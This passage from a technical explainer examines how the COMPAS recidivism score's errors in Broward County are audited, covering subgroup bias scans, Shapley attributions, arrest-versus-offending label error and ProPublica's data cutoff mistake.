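| More than 5 priors | 1,215 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.7 |
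| No priors | 2,085 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
| *Predictions from the decile and priors* | | | | |
| Men under 25 | 1,101 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Women charged with misdemeanors, in deciles 2, 3, 6, 9 and 10 | 202 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.4 |

About 146 more people with long records reoffended than their deciles implied, and about 188 fewer people with no record did. Criminal history is one of the main components of the COMPAS score, but priors evidently predict rearrest in Broward County more strongly than the decile reflects. If two people are at decile 6 and one has ten priors while the other has none, the one with ten is more likely to be rearrested. The other presumably reached decile 6 through other answers, such as those about drugs or criminal associates.

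The finding about young men is strong, with a p-value below 0.005. The finding about women is weaker, with a p-value of 0.035, and there is no obvious reason why deciles 2, 3, 6, 9 and 10 should differ from the other five. COMPAS probably does tend to over-predict risk for women with minor charges, but the list of deciles probably reflects some noise. The 17-point gap is probably too large as well, because the search selects the most extreme group. In Zhang and Neill's tests on several datasets, errors in the held-out half of the data had the same direction but were smaller.

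### Why race does not appear

Mase and colleagues found a negative attribution to race for Black defendants, but it includes the effect of rounding. The bias scan avoids rounding by using one probability for each label. With those probabilities, Black defendants reoffended about 2 percentage points *more* often than predicted, so there was little over-prediction by race for the scan to detect.

The scan could also have missed a small racial error. On a rough calculation, a 2-point error for all 3,175 Black defendants would score only about 3, while the women in the table scored 16 and barely reached significance. The error would have to be about 4 or 5 points for the scan to flag race alone. Zhang and Neill's result is therefore good evidence only against a large racial error in the decile-based probabilities.

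The scan's initial descriptions of both groups found after refitting included race. Adding a penalty for complexity removed race from both descriptions and lowered the scores only slightly. For example, the score for young men fell from 28.6 to 24.5 without race and decile in the description.

The negative attribution to sex for women is better supported. Rounding could not easily explain it, and the bias scan, which uses probabilities, also finds over-prediction for some women and under-prediction for young men.

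### Comparing a group with its counterpart

The bias scan tests whether a group's predictions match its outcomes, but not whether, for example, Black women fare differently from other women. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, built the conditional bias scan to make such comparisons. The analyst names a protected group, and the scan searches within it for the subgroup that differs most from similar people outside the protected group.

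The analyst also chooses whether to test error rates among people with the same outcome or calibration among people with the same score or label. In either case, a model estimates what to expect for each member of the protected group if membership made no difference. The model is fitted to people outside the group, with more weight on those who resemble its members. The scan then searches for the subgroup that differs most from these estimates. To judge significance, Boxer and colleagues shuffle group membership at random, repeat the search and compare the highest scan scores.

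Their main results for COMPAS concern race and age.

| Measure | Subgroup found | Rate | Comparison group | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Black men (1,168) | 44% | Other men (1,433) | 19% |
| False positive rate | Under 25, felony charge (403) | 55% | 25 or over, felony charge (1,583) | 29% |
| Share reoffending | Men 25 or over, 0–5 priors (2,867) | 35% | Men under 25, 0–5 priors (1,041) | 59% |
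| Share reoffending, high label only | Men 25 or over, 0–5 priors (772) | 52% | Men under 25, 0–5 priors (641) | 67% |

The false positive gap for Black men is slightly larger than the gap for all Black defendants, which is 42 against 20 per cent. The calibration tests found no Black subgroup that reoffended significantly less often than its COMPAS scores implied. Across all COMPAS scores, Black women came closest, with a test score of 2.2, compared with 92.6 for the older men.

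The conflict between error rates and calibration reappears within subgroups. Boxer and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data by raising one subgroup's true and predicted risk together. The error-rate tests flagged that subgroup even though its predictions were right, but the calibration test using probabilities did not. The result for Black men shows that they bear most of the burden ProPublica described, but it is not evidence that the score overstates their chance of rearrest.

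The finding about older men does concern the accuracy of the score. Boxer and colleagues report that COMPAS is well calibrated between younger and older defendants as a whole, but that among men with few priors and similar scores, older men reoffend less often than younger men. Their test adjusts for decile score but the rates in the table do not, so the table exaggerates this difference if younger men have higher deciles. Zhang and Neill's result for young men seems to reflect the same error, since a single probability for both age groups would be too low for the young and too high for the old. However, both results come from the same file, so neither independently confirms the other.

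Among people labelled high risk, 46 per cent of those with no priors reoffended, compared with 67 per cent of those with at least one. A judge who assumes the label means the same risk for both groups will therefore misjudge the risk of at least one.

### Multiaccuracy auditing

Multiaccuracy requires average errors to be close to zero in every group on a list. Multiaccuracy Boost, by Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, searches for violations by fitting a linear regression that predicts the model's errors from people's characteristics. It then checks on held-out data whether the predicted errors correlate with the real ones. If they do, it shifts the model's predictions slightly and repeats the process. The regression's output serves as $g$ in the multiaccuracy formula, $|\mathbb{E}[g(f-Y)]|$, so $g$ can now take any value instead of only 0 or 1.

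This procedure finds and corrects errors together, but it doesn't describe the affected group in terms such as "men under 25". GerryFair, a related method that looks for unequal error rates, also relies on linear regressions. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) criticises groups defined this way as much harder to interpret than combinations of characteristics.

Boxer and colleagues compared the conditional scan with both methods on 100 datasets that combined real COMPAS characteristics with simulated outcomes and predictions. They planted an error in a random subgroup and measured how much each method's detected group overlapped with that subgroup. The conditional scan was the most accurate, although Multiaccuracy Boost came close when the error affected the whole protected group.

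The comparison favoured the scan. The planted subgroups had exactly the form that the scan searches for, and Boxer and colleagues had to modify both of the other methods to look for errors in one direction. They acknowledge that the designers of those methods may not have been aiming for precise detection. Someone who only wants to correct a model may not need the mispredicted group to be named, but a court or a jail needs to know whose scores to distrust.

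### Finding a group versus dividing a residual

Cohort Shapley divides a person's residual among a list of variables. The bias scan returns one group without starting from a particular person, and it doesn't divide the error for young men between age and sex.

Suppose that men under 25, older men, women under 25 and older women each make up a quarter of the defendants. Predictions are right for everyone except men under 25, who reoffend 10 percentage points more often than predicted. With enough data, the bias scan would return men under 25. Cohort Shapley would assign each young man +0.0375 for age and +0.0375 for sex. It would also assign each older man +0.0125 for sex, although the predictions for older men are right. The +0.0125 correctly describes how the average residual changes as the analyst learns more about the person, but a reader could easily conclude that the model under-predicts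 for men of all ages.

The scan has the opposite weakness, because it reports the group with the highest score and can miss a small error that affects many people, as it might have done with race. An attribution assigns race a value however small the difference is. An analyst could first run a scan to locate the error, then attribute the probability residuals to see how the averages change with each variable.

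*Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) presents DiffSub, an algorithm that compares two populations and finds a describable subgroup in which their outcomes differ most. It favours subgroups that include many people from both populations and penalises those in which outcomes still depend on the other recorded characteristics. If no such dependence remains and the assumed causal relationships are right, the difference in outcomes can be interpreted causally. For COMPAS, an analyst could use race to define the two populations and the probability residual as the outcome. However, a causal interpretation would be hard to defend because the file omits many of the characteristics that affect both the score and rearrest.

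### How much evidence does a subgroup need?

Smaller groups give noisier estimates. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the point at which the uncertainty about a group's disparity exceeds the disparity. Beyond that point, a real disparity in a small group can go undetected, so finding no significant error is weak evidence that there is none. With very large samples, almost any difference is statistically significant. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, tested four models trained on National Institute of Justice data and counted even a 0.7-point difference in accuracy between Black and White people as significant. The models were biased against Black people on some measures, and unbiased or biased against White people on others. Joshi compared only these two groups.

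Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, separate the size of a difference from its statistical significance by asking the auditor to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable. Applying this to the positive predictive value of the COMPAS label, they concluded with 90 per cent confidence that it was at least 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White defendants. This lower bound exceeds a tolerance of 1 point but not one of 3. Their calculation treats the figure for White defendants as exact, but it comes from only 854 people. Allowing for its uncertainty reduces the bound to about 1.3 points.

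Differences by age and sex were larger. The bound for Black men under 25 was about 8 points above the White figure, and for young men of all races it was at least 6.5 points above. Most groups of women were below the overall average, and White women under 25 were at least 15 points below it. Tang and colleagues did not adjust these bounds for the number of groups they examined, and few White women under 25 have a high label (57 in the 6,172-person sample). The individual figures are therefore less reliable than the general pattern, which matches the bias scan's results.

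A stricter approach is to find the groups in one part of the data and test them in another. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with "pockets", sets of people whose characteristics predict the outcome in similar ways. For each pocket, it estimates the average error and how much that error differs between demographic groups, with confidence intervals adjusted for the number of pockets tested.

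They tried it on synthetic data based on a health-care algorithm whose scores they had converted into predictions of illness. The predictions were right on average but too low for the third of records with the most illness. That third included 49 per cent of Black patients' records and 33 per cent of White patients' records. Even within it, the predictions were too low by a larger amount for Black patients. An overall comparison by race would not have separated these two problems.

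The method needs only characteristics, outcomes and predictions, so it would work on the COMPAS file, but it tests only groups of at least 100 people. Modenesi and colleagues reserve 30 per cent of the data for testing. That would leave about 330 of Zhang and Neill's young men but only about 60 of the women with misdemeanor charges, too few to test. In simulations, the method did worse than a search based on the model's own errors when the planted error was unrelated to what predicts the outcome.

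### What refitting repairs

Once a scan has found a mispredicted group, the analyst can add that group to the model and fit it again. When Zhang and Neill added priors, people with long records got higher probabilities and people with none got lower ones. Each band of priors then had an average residual of zero in the data used for fitting. Adding a term for young men would do the same for them. Groups without a term in the model may still have nonzero average residuals, which is why Zhang and Neill scanned again.

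Refitting changes the probability attached to a decile, but not the decile itself, which only the vendor can recalculate. A county could still apply the correction by reading each decile alongside the person's number of priors. Correcting for young men is more contentious, since it would explicitly assign some people a higher risk because of their age and sex.

Better probabilities do not equalise false positive rates either. That requires changing which defendants are labelled high-risk. In *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023) tried this on the COMPAS data by changing the probability threshold for the label while leaving the predicted probabilities unchanged. With a threshold of 0.45 for everyone, the false positive rate was 44.8 per cent for Black defendants and 22.0 per cent for others. With thresholds of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.40 for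 others, the rates were 34.3 and 32.5 per cent.

Menghani and colleagues would accept a gap in false positive rates of up to $\lambda$ times the difference in the groups' estimated risks, with $\lambda$ chosen by policymakers. The single threshold fails this test unless $\lambda$ is at least about 3, which allows a 3-point gap for every point of difference in risk. They also tried correcting one subgroup after another, and found that this can make matters worse for a subgroup not yet corrected, because lowering one group's false positive rate lowers the average against which the others are judged.

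Modenesi and colleagues recommend testing any repair on data that was not used to find the problem. Zhang and Neill derived their COMPAS corrections from the same 6,172 people in whom they found the errors, so a county would need to check the corrections against its own records before relying on them.

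## How do errors in the recorded outcomes change the residuals?

The outcome in the Broward County file is a new arrest or charge, not a new offence. Many offences never lead to an arrest, and police sometimes arrest the wrong person. ProPublica also made a mistake when selecting people for its two-year file, which raised the recorded reoffending rate. Such errors change the residuals even when the score stays the same.

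Let $y^*$ be 1 for a person who really reoffended and 0 for one who did not, and let $y$ be the recorded outcome, as before. Then

$$y - \hat{y} = (y^* - \hat{y}) - (y^* - y).$$

The last term is 1 for a hidden reoffender, someone who reoffended but was never arrested, and −1 for someone wrongly recorded as reoffending. A group's average recorded residual therefore equals its true average residual, minus the share of hidden reoffenders, plus the share of people wrongly recorded as reoffending.

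### When police catch more reoffenders in one group

Suppose two groups are the same size and half the people in each reoffend. Police arrest 60 per cent of the reoffenders in group A and 50 per cent of those in group B. A score gives everyone a probability of 0.275, the average rearrest rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffend | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of reoffenders arrested | 0.60 | 0.50 |
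| Recorded reoffending rate | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average residual, recorded outcomes | +0.025 | −0.025 |
| Average residual, true outcomes | +0.225 | +0.225 |

The score underpredicts reoffending by the same large amount in both groups, but the recorded outcomes make it seem to predict too little in group A and too much in group B. Cohort Shapley with group as the only variable would therefore attribute +0.025 to membership of group A, although the true attribution is zero.

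Refitting the model with a term for group would make things worse by creating a difference between the groups' true residuals. The predictions would become 0.30 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which would bring the recorded residuals to zero but leave true residuals of +0.20 and +0.25.

Even if police catch the same share of reoffenders in each group, missed reoffending can distort a comparison of the groups' average residuals. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another reoffend, and police catch half of the reoffenders in each, the recorded rates are 30 and 20 per cent, so the recorded gap is half the true one. The difference in average residuals is unaffected only if undetected reoffenders make up the same share of each group.

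Policing also affects the inputs. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) compare two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because an offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is more likely than the other to be rearrested but less likely to reoffend. In the paper's simulations, adding neighbourhood to a model always improved its predictions of arrest, but worsened its predictions of behaviour when neighbourhood had only a weak effect on behaviour.

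A residual calculated from rearrests can have the wrong sign for offending. A model that ignored neighbourhood would seem to under-predict risk for people in heavily policed areas, even while over-predicting their offending relative to other people with the same record. The same could be true of some people with long records in Broward County. Zhang and Neill found that the deciles under-predict their rearrest, but the data don't show how much of this comes from where they live and how closely police watch them.

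### How closely does arrest follow offending?

The evidence of unequal arrest is strongest for drug offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite survey-based estimates that Black people make up 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users but 29 per cent of drug arrests, which is nearly three times as many arrests per user as for everyone else. Some of these arrests are for selling, but a Seattle study cited by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that police concentrated on certain areas and that Black people who delivered drugs were more likely to be arrested than White people who did so.

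Defenders of rearrest as a measure of reoffending usually point to violent crime. They argue that the racial mix of violent offenders described by victims roughly matches the mix among people arrested, and that police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for a violent crime than for a minor one. They also cite several studies of crimes known to the police, which found that Black offenders were *less* likely to be arrested than White offenders.

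In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this case on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White.

| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
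| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

White offenders had the higher arrest rate for every offence, though the differences for murder and rape were small. Much of the gap comes from geography. In Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26 per cent of simple assaults in Memphis and 54 per cent in the Nashville area. Black and White offenders had similar arrest rates within each place, but Memphis had 51 per cent of the state's incidents with Black offenders and 5 per cent of those with White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. This variation between places should matter less in data from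 a single county.

Controlling for the circumstances of the crime still left the odds of arrest for robbery about 1.27 times as high for White offenders. For assault, the odds were almost equal. These estimates changed, sometimes in sign, depending on which incidents were included, so they can't be read as the effect of an offender's race.

The results give no sign that police generally over-arrest Black people for violent crimes, which supports the defenders on that point, though the 16 states studied did not include Florida. The results also show that arrests measure violence very unevenly. A person who commits a rape is much less likely to be arrested than one who commits an aggravated assault, so a score checked against arrests could badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders. The data also omit unreported crimes, and a national survey found that victims reported only about two in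 five violent victimisations to the police in 2019.

Researchers can partly control for circumstances by comparing people who committed an offence together. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study by Lantz and Wenger in which Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested than their White partners, although Black offenders were less likely than White offenders to be arrested overall. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite the same study for an estimate that police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black people for an offence, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

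Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also estimated the racial gap in recorded reoffending among otherwise similar people in the COMPAS data at 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method. They consider this strong but not conclusive evidence of bias in arrests. The evidence seems weaker than that, because risk factors missing from the data could also explain the gap.

For Broward County, even the direction of the error is uncertain. The recorded outcome combines drug offences, for which police probably catch a larger share of Black offenders than of white offenders, with assaults and robberies, for which they may catch a smaller share.

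### How much hidden reoffending would overturn the findings?

Without a direct measure of offending, an analyst can still ask how large the error in recorded outcomes would have to be to change a conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They assumed that nobody was wrongly recorded as reoffending and that the records for Black defendants were complete, so only White defendants could be hidden reoffenders. They called these assumptions implausible but useful for simplicity, and suggested reading the hidden share, $\alpha$, as the extra hidden reoffending among White defendants compared with Black defendants. They made no assumption about which White defendants were hidden reoffenders.

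Let $p_{00}$ and $p_{01}$ be the shares of White defendants who have no recorded reoffence and a low or high label, respectively, and let $\alpha_1$ be the share who are hidden reoffenders with a high label. The true false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR}^* = \frac{p_{01} - \alpha_1}{p_{00} + p_{01} - \alpha}.$$

Correcting the records removes every hidden reoffender from the denominator of the false positive rate, because that person did reoffend. It also removes those with a high label from the numerator, because their label was right. The corrected rate is highest if all the hidden reoffenders had low labels and lowest if they all had high ones.

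If Black and White defendants really reoffend at the same rate, $\alpha$ must be 0.12. With ProPublica's counts, the White false positive rate would then be between 5 and 29 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for Black defendants. The White false negative rate would be between 37 and 60 per cent, compared with 28 per cent. Both gaps would remain, whoever the hidden reoffenders were. So if the true base rates are equal, unequal recorded base rates can't fully explain the unequal error rates.

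The average label residual doesn't depend on who the hidden reoffenders are. It would rise from +0.046 to +0.166 for White defendants and stay at −0.074 for Black defendants. The gap between the groups would double from 0.12 to 0.24, which equals the difference between the groups' shares labelled high.

Calibration is more sensitive to these errors. Flores and colleagues had found no significant effect of race once the decile score was known. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that this kind of test could fail if 4 per cent of White defendants had reoffended without it being recorded, depending on those defendants' scores. At about 7 per cent, the test would fail whatever their scores. The score would then understate the risk of White defendants relative to Black defendants.

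A second test, which compares the races decile by decile, could fail with only 20 hidden reoffenders in the worst case, where all of them are at decile 8. When Fogliato and colleagues limited the number of hidden reoffenders at each decile to a tenth of the recorded White reoffenders there, the test failed with 30, spread over deciles 6 to 8. They acknowledge that real hidden reoffenders are likely to be scattered across the scores, so the 7 per cent figure is a better guide than the figure of 20 people.

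The probability residuals from the two labels give a similar threshold. In ProPublica's file of 7,214 people, these residuals average +0.025 for Black defendants and −0.023 for White defendants. If the share of hidden reoffenders were 4.8 points higher among White defendants than among Black defendants, counting them would make the two averages equal. If the difference were larger, the predictions would overstate Black defendants' risk relative to White defendants'. If the share were higher among Black defendants, which the figures for robbery and assault suggest is possible, the existing gap would widen.

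Hidden reoffending can also explain an apparent bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that seemed to overestimate the risk of White offenders. The score would pass the decile-by-decile test if 1,001 of the 31,607 White offenders were hidden reoffenders, meaning the records missed only 6.9 per cent of the White offenders who reoffended.

### The error in ProPublica's two-year file

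The criminal records ProPublica used ended on 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if COMPAS had scored them by 1 April 2014. It applied this cutoff only to people who did not reoffend, because it kept anyone who had either two years of follow-up or a new offence within two years. Barenstein found the mistake by plotting the assessment dates, which showed that everyone in the file assessed after the cutoff had reoffended.

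There were 998 such people, nearly a third of the recorded reoffenders. Barenstein corrected the file by removing them. The residuals below come from his counts, with every label unchanged.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 61.4% | 52.4% |
| Share of people labelled low who reoffended | 31.2% | 23.9% |
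| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Average label residual, everyone | −0.009 | −0.071 |
| Average label residual, Black defendants | −0.074 | −0.137 |
| Average label residual, White defendants | +0.046 | −0.016 |

The false positive rate can't change, because the correction removes only people who reoffended. The false negative rate hardly changes, because the 998 people removed had almost the same mix of low and high labels as the other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding about unequal error rates therefore still holds. The predictive values that Northpointe relied on are too high in the original file. The correction lowers them from 63 to 55 per cent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 per cent for White defendants, which widens the gap between the groups. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues both overlooked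 the error when they criticised ProPublica's work.

With the predictions fixed, the correction lowers the average residual, because each of the 998 removed defendants had a residual of 0 or +1. The average for White defendants changes from positive to negative, so the labels now slightly over-predict for both races. But the gap between the races barely changes, from 0.120 to 0.121, so the attribution to race would probably change little.

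If the analyst recalculates the probabilities from the corrected file, the probability residuals again average zero for the whole sample. With one probability for each label, the residuals average about +0.028 for Black defendants and −0.028 for White defendants, close to the +0.025 and −0.023 in the original file. An analyst who kept the old probabilities would over-predict by about 8 percentage points overall.

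The recorded outcomes also contain smaller errors. ProPublica checked 400 cases and found that 3.75 per cent were matched to the wrong criminal record because of mistakes in names or birth dates. A mismatch can add a false reoffence or hide a real one. Barenstein notes that people who moved to another state or died may also count as not having reoffended.

### When the score changes the outcome

Officials use COMPAS to decide whom to detain and supervise, and these decisions can change what people do and whether police find out about it. Residuals don't account for any such effect of the score on the recorded outcome.

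Suppose 60 of 100 people with high scores would reoffend without any intervention, and the score correctly gives each of the 100 a probability of 0.60. The county then provides treatment and supervision that keep 15 people from reoffending. With 45 recorded reoffenders, the average residual is −0.15, so a successful programme makes an accurate prediction look too high. Closer supervision can also raise the residual. If 60 people reoffend but officers detect 42 of them instead of the usual 30, the recorded rate rises by 12 percentage points with no change in behaviour.

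In Broward County, 59 per cent of Black and 35 per cent of White defendants had a high label, so either effect could alter the comparison between the races. Judges may add to this by treating people with the same score differently. Bao and colleagues cite studies suggesting that judges depart from a tool's recommendations more often for Black than for White defendants.

Detention also limits which outcomes can be observed, because people in jail have little opportunity to be arrested for a new offence. ProPublica tried to allow for this by keeping non-reoffenders only if they had spent two years outside custody. It did not apply the same condition to reoffenders, so the two groups have different follow-up periods. Barenstein estimates that fewer than 2 per cent of the recorded reoffenders committed the new offence in custody, and that removing them would lower the base rate by less than a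 percentage point.

The effect of detention on later behaviour is harder to remove. Bo Cowgill, whom Barenstein cites, used the COMPAS data to compare people just above and just below the boundaries between risk bands. These people should have similar risks, so a sharp difference in how courts treat them is probably due to the score. Cowgill found that the score affected bail decisions, and reported that longer detention affects later reoffending. An analyst could use the same comparison to estimate how much of a residual comes from the county's response to the score. Barenstein was unsure whether Cowgill had corrected the cutoff error.

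### Does the outcome suit a pretrial decision?

Flores and colleagues object that the recidivism scale was not designed for people awaiting trial. This objection matters more for conclusions about how well COMPAS works in general than for conclusions about Broward County. People on probation or parole may have different risks at the same decile, so their residuals could be quite different.

Arrest is a better outcome for evaluating the COMPAS scale than for evaluating a judge's decision to release someone. ProPublica points out that Northpointe's 2009 validation study also counted arrests. Judges deciding on release have a narrower concern because, according to Bao and colleagues, preventing flight and violent crime are among the only grounds that US courts accept for detention before trial. A minor drug arrest 18 months later, perhaps long after the case has closed, counts as a prediction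 error if the defendant was labeled low risk, but it is little evidence that release was a mistake.

Rearrest is the right outcome to use for some purposes. For example, a jail that wants to forecast how many people police will bring in should compare its predictions with arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, who are strongly critical of COMPAS, accept that it is not biased as a measure of rearrest, but they object to treating the result as a measure of reoffending.

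Other outcomes also have problems. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of AI in judicial decisions, recommends putting more trust in studies of outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as failure to appear in court. Broward County's defendants received a separate COMPAS score for failure to appear, but ProPublica did not analyse it. Bao and colleagues warn that people often miss court because of work or transport, so a missed hearing is a bad measure of flight and may be more common among poorer defendants. Surveys that ask people about their own offending can reveal crimes unknown to the police, but Fogliato and colleagues note that most cover young people in particular places.

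Arrest for a violent crime would be closer to what a judge needs to know. ProPublica published data on this too, but only 652 of the 4,020 people in its main analysis reoffended violently. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, confirms that the violent file has the same cutoff error. Barenstein also found that the published version wrongly leaves out people rearrested for nonviolent offences instead of counting them as not having reoffended violently. Anyone who wants residuals for violent crime would have to rebuild the file first.

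## Does an attribution to race show that the model used race?

An attribution to race doesn't show that the model used race. It is easy to confuse three claims:

- Race is informative about the residual, meaning that the expected residual changes when an analyst learns a defendant's race.
- The formula uses race, or a proxy for it, as an input.
- Changing a defendant's race would change the score.

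Cohort Shapley supports only the claim that race is informative. Mase and colleagues (2021) say the method doesn't address counterfactuals, such as whether a Black defendant would have had a low label if he had been White.

"Changing a defendant's race" can also mean two things. The first is editing the race column and leaving everything else alone, which would not change a COMPAS score because race is not an input. The second is imagining that the person had lived as a member of another race, perhaps in a different neighbourhood and with a different arrest record. That could change the score a great deal, but no table of outcomes and predictions can show by how much. Some statisticians doubt that the question makes sense. Mase and colleagues cite the maxim "no causation without manipulation", which would rule out causal claims about anything nobody could intervene to change. They also cite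 Judea Pearl's objection that this rule would stop us from saying that the moon causes the tides.

### Different formulas, same attributions

Cohort Shapley needs only a table of each person's variables, outcome and prediction. Two formulas that produce the same predictions therefore get the same attributions, even if they work differently.

Suppose that a questionnaire gives every defendant in a dataset either 2 points or 8. One formula labels people high risk if they have at least 5 points. Another adds a point for Black defendants and then applies the same threshold. The extra point turns 2 into 3 and 8 into 9, so nobody's label changes. Every cohort therefore has the same average under both formulas, and race gets the same attribution, although only one formula uses race. Changing the race of anyone in the dataset would not change their label under either formula, but the second formula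 would label a new defendant with 4 points high risk if Black and low risk if White.

Conversely, the same formula can get different attributions in different data. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals*, consider a linear formula with weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ on two standardised variables whose correlation is $\alpha$. For someone with a value of 1 on both, the observational version of SHAP gives the second variable

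$$\beta_2 + \frac{\alpha(\beta_1 - \beta_2)}{2}.$$

With weights of 3 and 1 and no correlation, the attributions are also 3 and 1. With a correlation of 0.8, they are 2.2 and 1.8. Even if the formula ignored the second variable (a weight of 0), its attribution at that correlation would be 1.2.

An attribution of zero is equally poor evidence that a formula ignores a variable. *Shapley Residuals* gives the example of a college that scores applicants by $g + d - 2gd$ and admits those who score above zero. Here $g$ is 1 for women and −1 for men, and $d$ is 1 or −1 depending on the department. In the department coded 1, a woman scores 0 and is rejected, while a man scores 2 and is admitted. If all four combinations are equally common, gender gets an attribution of zero for the woman's score. Learning her gender before her department raises the expected score by 1, learning it afterwards lowers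 the expected score by 1, and the attribution is the average of the two. The attribution also depends on which output is explained, since gender would get −0.25 if the analyst explained the admission decision (1 or 0) instead of the score.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that exact Shapley values fail in the same two ways. They give credit to some features that are irrelevant to a prediction and no credit to some that are relevant.

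### What an unrecorded variable can do

An apparent race effect may come from something the public file leaves out. Suppose a questionnaire asks whether a person's friends have ever been arrested, but the file omits the answer. A tool gives everyone who says yes a 0.60 probability of reoffending and everyone who says no a 0.30 probability, whatever group they belong to. The tool puts too much weight on the answer, because only 40 per cent of those who say yes reoffend.

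| | People | Prediction | Reoffending rate | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, yes | 60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Group A, no | 40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Group B, yes | 20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Group B, no | 80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The average residual is −0.12 in group A, −0.04 in group B and −0.08 overall. If group is the only recorded variable, it gets an attribution of −0.04 for members of A and +0.04 for members of B. However, people who gave the same answer have the same average residual in both groups, so group A's average is lower only because more of its members said yes.

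Adding the answer to the list of variables would only halve the attribution to group, to −0.02 for members of A, because the analyst still learns the group first in one of the two orders. Comparing the groups among people who gave the same answer would instead test whether the answer explains the whole difference.

Leaving out a variable can also hide a race effect. In another invented case, reoffending depends only on the answer, but the tool uses only group membership.

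| | People | Prediction | Reoffending rate | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, yes | 60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Group A, no | 40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Group B, yes | 20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Group B, no | 80 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The residuals average zero in each group, so group gets an attribution of exactly zero when the answer is left out, even though group is the only variable the tool uses. When the answer is included, group gets an average attribution of about −0.02 for members of A and +0.02 for members of B. The tool gives members of A a probability 10 percentage points higher than it gives members of B who gave the same answer and are equally likely to reoffend.

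The Broward County file has no data on criminal associates or drug involvement, so the published attributions to race could be wrong in either direction, and a larger sample with the same columns would not fix this.

### Credit shared among correlated variables

Even with no missing variables, race's attribution depends on which others are on the list. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show this by adding an exact duplicate of one variable. Suppose that the list contains a protected attribute and one other variable. Let $\Delta_1$ be the change in the average when the analyst learns the protected attribute first, and $\Delta_2$ the change when the analyst learns it after the other variable. The attribute's attribution is

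$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_2 \quad\text{without the duplicate, and}\quad \tfrac{1}{3}\Delta_1 + \tfrac{1}{6}\Delta_2 \quad\text{with it.}$$

In three of the six possible orders, the attribute comes after its duplicate and adds nothing. The duplicate gets the same reduced credit.

In the earlier example where neighbourhood duplicated group, $\Delta_1$ was −0.11 and $\Delta_2$ was −0.08, so the attribution to group shrank from −0.095 to −0.05. The attributions to group and neighbourhood summed to −0.10, which differs from the original −0.095. The attribution to priors also changed, from −0.295 to −0.29, although the duplicate contained no new information about priors. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same function could therefore reach different results.

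Partial overlap between variables has a similar effect to exact duplication, which is rare in real data. If race were the only variable in the COMPAS analysis, it would be attributed the whole difference between each group's average residual and the overall average, which is −0.045 for Black defendants and +0.068 for White defendants. Including sex, age, priors and charge brings both attributions about a fifth closer to zero.

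As a remedy, Frye and co-workers propose averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If group membership affects people's arrest records, the analyst would always add group before priors. In the worked example, group would then get −0.11, and a neighbourhood variable that was purely a consequence of group would get zero. This prevents proxies from receiving attribution that belongs to a protected attribute, but only if the analyst knows which variables cause which. Kumar and colleagues consider the method's sensitivity to this prior knowledge a significant limitation.

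### A causal estimate of the effect of race

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make the stronger claim that race causes higher COMPAS scores. They estimate that Black people's scores are 12 to 19 per cent higher than other people's, other things being equal. They used three kinds of method, two of which come from *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Khademi, Lee and colleagues, 2019).

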